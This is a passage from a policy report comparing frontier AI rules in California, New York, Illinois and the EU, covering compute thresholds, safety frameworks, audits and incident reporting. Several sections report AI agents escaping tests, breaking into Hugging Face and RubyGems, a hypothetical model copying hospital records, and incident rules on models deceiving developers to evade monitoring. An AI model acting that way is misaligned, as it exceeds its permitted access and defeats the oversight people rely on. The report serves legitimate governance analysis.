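| The same, with 20 billion parameters active | 1.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Only with a dangerous speciality or ability |
| 1 trillion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^25 | Above | Below | Listed for its size |
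| 500 billion active parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above | Listed for its compute |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | Below | Below | Only with a dangerous speciality or ability |

A great advantage of using compute as the threshold is that a developer can tell before training starts whether the law will apply, because it has to plan the run, reserve the chips and pay for the electricity. The figure is harder for outsiders to determine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has counted 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. Where a company keeps the model's size and training data secret, Epoch infers the compute from the model's test scores. Regulators use compute as a stand-in for ability, so they would have trouble enforcing a threshold with estimates that are themselves inferred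 from ability. A compulsory filing would give them the developer's own figure.

### Revenue or tested ability instead

New York uses both revenue and compute to decide who must file a disclosure statement. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and a high threshold spares universities and small businesses the paperwork. But revenue measures sales, and a model can be dangerous before anyone has bought it. Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion, has no product and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would not have to file a disclosure statement. It would still have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, as EconoTimes notes, so the office might first learn of the company after an incident.

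A test of ability comes closest to measuring what officials worry about. The federal order of June 2026 uses one, a classified benchmark for cyber skills, and can therefore catch a small model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. But a developer can't know the result until it has a model to test, and under that order it can't see the threshold either. A test also finds only the dangers its designers thought to look for. McKernon and colleagues regard ability as the ideal basis for a register but judged the tests of 2024 inadequate, so they settled on compute, data and size as substitutes until better tests arrive.

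The right compute threshold for registration depends partly on what developers must do once a model crosses it. If they only have to file a form and two updates a year, including some harmless models does little harm, and a low threshold makes sense. A low threshold would be much harder to defend if every model above it had to wait for a regulator's permission.

### How a capable model can stay below the line

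Training compute was never a perfect measure of a model's ability, and developers have found more ways to improve ability without a matching increase in training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier abilities while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an already trained model, or use an unusually large amount of compute when running the model.

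In distillation, a common form of reuse, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". The student gains much of the teacher's skill for a fraction of the cost. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table could be such a student. Its own training compute is far below every general compute threshold, even if training its teacher took 10^26 operations. New York's definition counts the original training run and any later changes to the same model but does not mention distillation, so the teacher's compute apparently doesn't count towards a student built from scratch.

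Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. It typically needs less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). New York adds fine-tuning compute to the original total, which stops a developer from splitting one large run into several smaller ones. But the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the full amount of compute. A company that uses little compute to retrain another firm's model for cyberattacks seems to fall outside the definition.

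Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds, fits the thresholds better, and New York expressly counts it. Its compute is hard to calculate because the model may produce thousands of attempts for each update to its weights. The formula C = 6ND was designed for training on a fixed dataset and can miss much of the compute used for these attempts. A law that relies on compute should therefore require developers to report how many operations their chips actually performed, and use the formula only as a check.

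*Beyond Training* finds that every existing threshold depends on training compute and that none attaches a duty to run-time compute. Yet a model can produce better answers without any change to its weights if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four operations at run time for every one in training, and predicts that the balance will shift further towards run time.

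Adding training and run-time compute together would not solve this, because even a very long answer would barely change the total. The 200-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer of a million tokens takes 4 × 10^17. Its training took 45 million times as much. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute, in which each tenfold increase in either one adds a fixed amount to the score. This treats the two as partial substitutes, which is roughly how developers use them. But someone would have to set the weights by experiment, and the score would depend on how much run-time compute a customer chose to use, so a model could cross the threshold months after release without its developer changing anything.

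Rising efficiency may be the hardest problem for a fixed compute threshold. McKernon and colleagues, writing in September 2024, cite estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight to nine months. If that pace continued, a developer in December 2026 would need only an eighth to a tenth as much compute for the same performance. The model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations would then match a 2024 model trained with at least 1.4 × 10^26. New York's law would have covered the 2024 model but would not cover the newer one.

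Companies are spending more on training, so more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle many models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would shorten the list but miss models trained more efficiently. Europe already faces this choice. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the European Commission to update its 2023 threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

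*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is strong against a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe, but weaker against a register that uses compute as a first filter and adds models with a demonstrated dangerous ability, as the 2024 proposal does. Even under that proposal, someone would have to keep revising the numbers. New York has made revision slow by putting the figure of 10^26 in the statute itself. DIGIT may recommend a change in its annual reports, which begin in 2028, but the legislature would have to pass it.

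### Keeping the file secret

A register like the one McKernon and colleagues propose would put facts about every leading model in one place, which would make it useful to rivals, criminals and foreign spies. Details of a model's design and training could help a competitor copy it. Test results could help an attacker find out which model best answers questions about pathogens and which of its safeguards fail. Descriptions of each company's security would help a thief choose a target.

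Governments have a mixed record of keeping such files secure. In 2015, hackers based in China stole 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. Models that find unknown software flaws, such as Mythos, have since made databases harder to defend.

McKernon and colleagues would protect sensitive information mainly by collecting less of it. The register would not hold model weights, training data or the location of data centres, and companies would describe their designs too loosely for anyone to reproduce them. Only approved officials could read the entries, while the public could check only whether a model was registered. The agency would follow an established information security standard such as ISO/IEC 27001.

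These limits reduce the damage from a leak but make the register less useful to anyone outside government. Independent researchers could not compare models or notice that an entry looked wrong, and the public would have to trust officials to act on what they read. The file would also still contain test results and security measures, which are among the most useful facts to both a regulator and a thief. Storing those fields separately and letting fewer people open them would be safer.

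New York's disclosure list avoids most of this because it holds little worth stealing. The state's more sensitive material is in the confidential reports on risks from internal use. DIGIT must restrict access to these reports, which are exempt from public-records requests, but may share them with other government bodies. Narayan proposes that New York share safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. More states could then learn of a danger early without each building its own system, but each official given access would add another account that an attacker could steal.

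## Published safety plans in California, New York and Illinois

New York's law includes a list of developers, but it mostly concerns safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for finding and reducing catastrophic risks from their models. California, New York and Illinois let each large developer write its own plan but require the developer to publish and follow it. Defenders call this approach "trust but verify". They think companies know more than legislators about testing frontier models, and that the state should gather evidence before setting its own standards.

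### California's first attempt

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained and required yearly outside audits from 2026.

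The bill would not have created a licensing system, because no official would have had to approve a release. The developer would have judged the risk, and the attorney general could have sued if it judged badly. The bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI policies by the Washington think tank CSIS.

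Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it targeted models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security if a smaller, specialised model proved just as dangerous. He also objected that its strict rules applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. OpenAI and other large technology companies had opposed the bill, arguing that it would hold back the AI economy.

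Newsom's complaint about size fits poorly with his signing of SB 53 exactly a year later. That law also covers only models above 10^26 operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. It changed developers' duties more, dropping the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. CSIS finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the shutdown requirement.

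When Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, he commissioned a report on frontier AI policy. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, including evaluations by outside experts. In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 along those lines, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. CSIS reports that a requirement to hire an outside evaluator was added to the bill that month, but the final text did not include it. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

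### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also has more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold New York uses. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

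Only large developers must publish a framework. It has to cover ten subjects, including:

- how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and tests whether a model has reached them;
- what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use;
- how it uses outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering;
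- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets round the company's oversight.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. Many companies already publish most of this in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model, and the law accepts a system card as the report.

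Companies may black out details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

### No test to pass

SB 53 requires a company to explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, and to summarise the assessments that its own framework calls for. A company whose framework calls for few assessments therefore has little to summarise. The law does not name a test, set a score or forbid a release because of a bad result.

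Suppose again that the developer of Alder, the imaginary model, finds in September that the model might help a novice make a nerve agent. The company must include a summary of that result in its report, perhaps with details blacked out. Whether it can release Alder depends on the framework it wrote earlier. If the framework rules out releasing such a model until the safeguards withstand a stated number of attacks, releasing Alder sooner would break the law. If the framework lets executives decide by weighing risks against benefits, they can lawfully approve the release. The company can also amend a strict rule that has become inconvenient without outside approval.

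A company that makes precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. The law may lead careful developers to use looser wording, the opposite of what legislators wanted. Customers, investors and journalists can press for precision by comparing the published frameworks.

Safety plans published under the law are still worth more than the earlier voluntary ones. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its plan. Both rules exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that breaks either rule or fails to follow its plan.

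### Incidents inside and outside the company

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt;
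- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

This list proved too narrow in the law's first year. None of the July 2026 break-ins by AI agents triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Wiener considers the omission a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

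In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Fortune quotes an expert who thinks the change could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

The second half of OpenAI's proposal matters more than the first. SB 53 already covers unreleased models to some extent, since its incident form must record whether internal use was involved. But three of the four definitions depend on death, injury or a catastrophe, and an agent can steal a company's data without causing any of them. If Alder copied patient records from the hospital and nobody was hurt, its developer would probably have nothing to report, even though Alder had been publicly released. The break-in would count as an incident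 under OpenAI's definition.

The law deals with unreleased models mainly through confidential summaries. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. They would be the state's only regular source of information about Alder between April, when engineers start using the model, and its release in September.

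### Whistleblowers

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell the employee each month what the company has done about the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

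If a covered employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This protection is strong, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to discover a danger may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

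"Illusion" overstates the problem, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, and a company that ignores its own framework violates SB 53. Those employees lack protection when they report dangers that break no rule, and a vague framework makes this more common.

### New York's supervising office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the replacement, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The first version also required outside evaluations, CSIS notes, but that requirement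 met fierce opposition and was dropped.

The New York State Senate's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That period starts when they establish that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company can't postpone its report by keeping an internal investigation open. New York copied California's four definitions of such an incident, so its officials will hear sooner than California's, but about the same small set of events.

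New York's more important addition is DIGIT, the office that keeps the list of developers. California divides the work between its Office of Emergency Services, attorney general and Department of Technology, and gives none of them general power to make rules. DIGIT can make rules, including on what a company must disclose after an incident, and could perhaps use them to learn about break-ins that injure nobody, without new legislation.

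Because large developers pay DIGIT's costs, its budget may be easier to defend when government money is tight. Developers need DIGIT's consent to send their internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. That phrase is not in the California law, and a regulator could use it to reject a plan with little substance.

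### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the first to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent third party each year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the duty applies.

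Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The company must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but it may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

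The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and why, and how good its internal controls are, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The Illinois act goes further than the White House accord of September 2026, under which auditors report to the company's board. But the Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its plan, and the act does not require anyone to judge whether the plan was good enough, so a developer with a weak plan could pass every year. The state also sees only the redacted report, so officials may struggle to tell whether a company has removed trade secrets or embarrassing information.

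| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
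| Who pays for supervision | The state | Large developers | Large developers |

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard. Levi and colleagues place the Illinois act in an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. The second view fits the texts better, because the three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. A company that reports within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will therefore have met most of its duties in the other two states. Few developers could avoid the laws by leaving the three states, which make up roughly 40% of the American AI market according to legislators cited by Dougherty (2026).

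### How companies have complied

Only California's law has been in force long enough to show results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But the institute, which favours much stricter rules, found that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach to these matters, which they can do without committing themselves to much.

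The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026, a month after California's law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it the company's first model with "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop any model at that risk level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

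OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording on this point was ambiguous, which it said it had clarified in the new model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, which in its view GPT-5.3-Codex had not passed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the documents ambiguous.

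The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI may well have been right about what its staff meant when they wrote the framework. But it settled the question itself, in a report published with the model, when a strict reading would have been against its interests. Under the Illinois law, an outside auditor would at least have had to consider both readings, though perhaps months after the release.

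Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The episode also counts in the law's favour, because the watchdog had a published framework to check OpenAI's conduct against, and the statute meant that breaking a promise would risk more than mainly the company's reputation.

### Should companies write their own rules?

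Critics object first that companies set their own standards. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that the frameworks depend on trusting companies to define the thresholds for danger, measure the risks honestly and act on what they find. It argues that even a company founded with safety in mind comes under pressure to put profit first, because it needs investors' money to stay at the frontier.

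Critics also doubt that anyone checks the plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found no dedicated regulator and no rules on how to test a model's safeguards.

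Two recent studies defend the approach. In October 2026 John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In November Singer and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, described an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out because it produces evidence for later laws while companies use their own expertise to manage the risks.

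The Carnegie study also supports the critics. It calls SB 53 a first step and finds that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Its contributors know the subject well, but several have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and another, Michael Chen, at the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, is now at OpenAI.

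The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows why the defenders worry about fixed tests. If California had written a test for long-range autonomy into SB 53 in 2025, it would probably have chosen a rough substitute, since even OpenAI had nothing better. Developers might then have trained their models to do well on that test, and officials might have kept trusting it after it stopped measuring anything useful.

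Illinois avoids this problem by requiring an audit of whether companies keep their promises, without prescribing specific tests. A second New York State Senate bill, which Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would require DIGIT to set standards for companies' safety plans by July 2028 and review those standards every year. Companies would still write their own plans, but DIGIT could find them inadequate.

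The case for waiting also depends on how much the state learns in the meantime. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. Because the law covers so few companies and defines incidents so narrowly, the report could be almost empty even after a year of serious break-ins. A broader duty to report incidents would give legislators better evidence without committing the state to any particular test.

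In September 2026, amid alarm over the break-ins, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). California legislators introduced two further bills, AB 1 and SB 27, on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB*, a commentary on both, that AB 1 would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

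## Legal duties to evaluate in the European Union and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Developers can still release a model without prior approval, and the authority steps in afterwards if it thinks they met these duties poorly. California instead lets developers decide how much to test a model, provided they publish their plan and follow it. South Korea's requirements are similar to the European Union's but lighter.

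Supporters think a legal duty to evaluate avoids two problems. Companies can skip voluntary tests that might delay a launch, and an approval system makes every launch wait for officials who may be short of staff. A duty to evaluate gives the work to the company, which knows the model best, and lets officials concentrate on the worrying cases. However, officials might not act until a model is already in use, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm.

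### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimates in its published answers to common questions that training at this level costs tens of millions of euros.

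The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers criteria such as the model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it. A small model that learned its skills from a much larger one could therefore still face the full duties if the Commission finds out about it, whereas New York's law apparently can't ensure that such a model would.

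Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER V*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing power in advance, the deadline can pass long before training ends. If the developer of the imaginary model Alder planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, it would have to notify the Commission by January, eight months before release.

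The company can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. For instance, inefficient training might have left the model no better than far smaller ones. If the arguments don't convince the Commission, the classification stands. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, which serves as a modest public register.

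### The four duties

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
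- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

These four duties add to lighter ones that apply to all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documents and publishing a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its model's weights may be exempt from some of the lighter duties, but not from any of these four.

The EU rules cover risks beyond those in the American state laws. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

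The EU AI Act requires a company to reduce its risks but, like California's SB 53, doesn't state how much risk may remain. A company still can't satisfy Article 55 by promising little, because officials could compare its tests with the state of the art and find them inadequate.

### Separate rules for high-risk systems

The Act also regulates "high-risk" AI systems under a separate set of rules, which people often confuse with the first. These rules apply based on what a system is for, regardless of how much computation went into it. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.

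The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the maker does the assessment itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing approval procedure. Makers of systems for the listed uses must generally also register them in an EU database, most of which the public can search.

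Suppose a recruitment firm uses the AI model Alder to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm must assess and register the tool, while Alder's developer must evaluate the model for systemic risk, and neither can rely on the other's paperwork to meet its duty.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't specify when to test, for how long or with whose help. Independent experts filled in these details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. The Code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to systemic-risk models.

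A signatory must have its safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission. During development, it runs lighter tests at points chosen beforehand, such as each time training compute reaches a certain level. Before release, it carries out a full assessment. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. If it sends an interim report instead, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later. It generally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

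The full assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Testers must try hard to draw out what the model can do, because a weak test would miss abilities that a determined criminal might find. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone suitable. To use the second exception, the company must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

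The company also defines in advance how much risk it will accept, and it may not go ahead if the model exceeds that level. As in California, the developer makes the decisive judgment, but the AI Office receives the company's reasoning and results nearly unredacted and can challenge them.

The Code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
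| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Alder's break-in at the hospital looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, so Alder's developer would have five days to report it. California's law probably wouldn't cover the break-in.

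Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with the law and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the same choice between signing and satisfying the Code's three chapters some other way. A company that does not sign gains some freedom over its methods, but it must explain more and should expect more questions.

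### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies about the duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

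The Commission has used the mildest of these powers, requesting information, the most. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests asked how companies protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. The safety questions went only to selected developers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with others, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026).

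In September the Commission's tone hardened. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the break-ins by their agents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

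By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) had used the word "investigating" in October, but it described only questioning.

The slow start is partly deliberate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reports that the AI Office has said dialogue will remain its main tool and that it will use formal powers where dialogue falls short. The office is also small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. That is about one person for each of the 33 disclosed models that Epoch AI estimates to be above the EU threshold. The whole office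 has more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 outside scientists also helps.

The office has so few staff that it has to trust much of what companies tell it. According to Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers pointed out in an open letter in November that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The request is sensible, since the case for intervening afterwards depends on officials noticing when something is wrong.

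### Incidents that fall between the rules

In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI never filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Soares says the Act required a report, while Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

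The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that enters a software service it was not meant to access and does little damage may fall outside this definition. The Code, which OpenAI signed, has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches that fits better, but whether such a breach is "serious" is still open to argument.

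OpenAI disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the law required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

Whether the duties applied is a harder question because the models in these incidents were often still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told her that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product reaches the market.

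Article 55 of the Act expressly covers risks from a model's development, which supports the Commission. But Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". That exception probably doesn't cover an agent that accidentally breaks out of a simulation into the real world, because the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial that gathers data outside the laboratory.

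The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since harm caused during testing is no less serious because the model is unreleased. Its position is strongest for a model that the company later sells, because the company can't properly assess the risks on release day if it didn't monitor the model during training. It is weakest for a research model that never leaves the company, which is mostly what the Hugging Face break-in involved. Withdrawal and recall don't work for such a model because it was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, whom Soares also quotes, wants regulators to specify other remedies, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the fault.

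### What the digital omnibus changed

Companies had complained for years that the AI Act was too burdensome and its timetable too short. The EU responded with the digital omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

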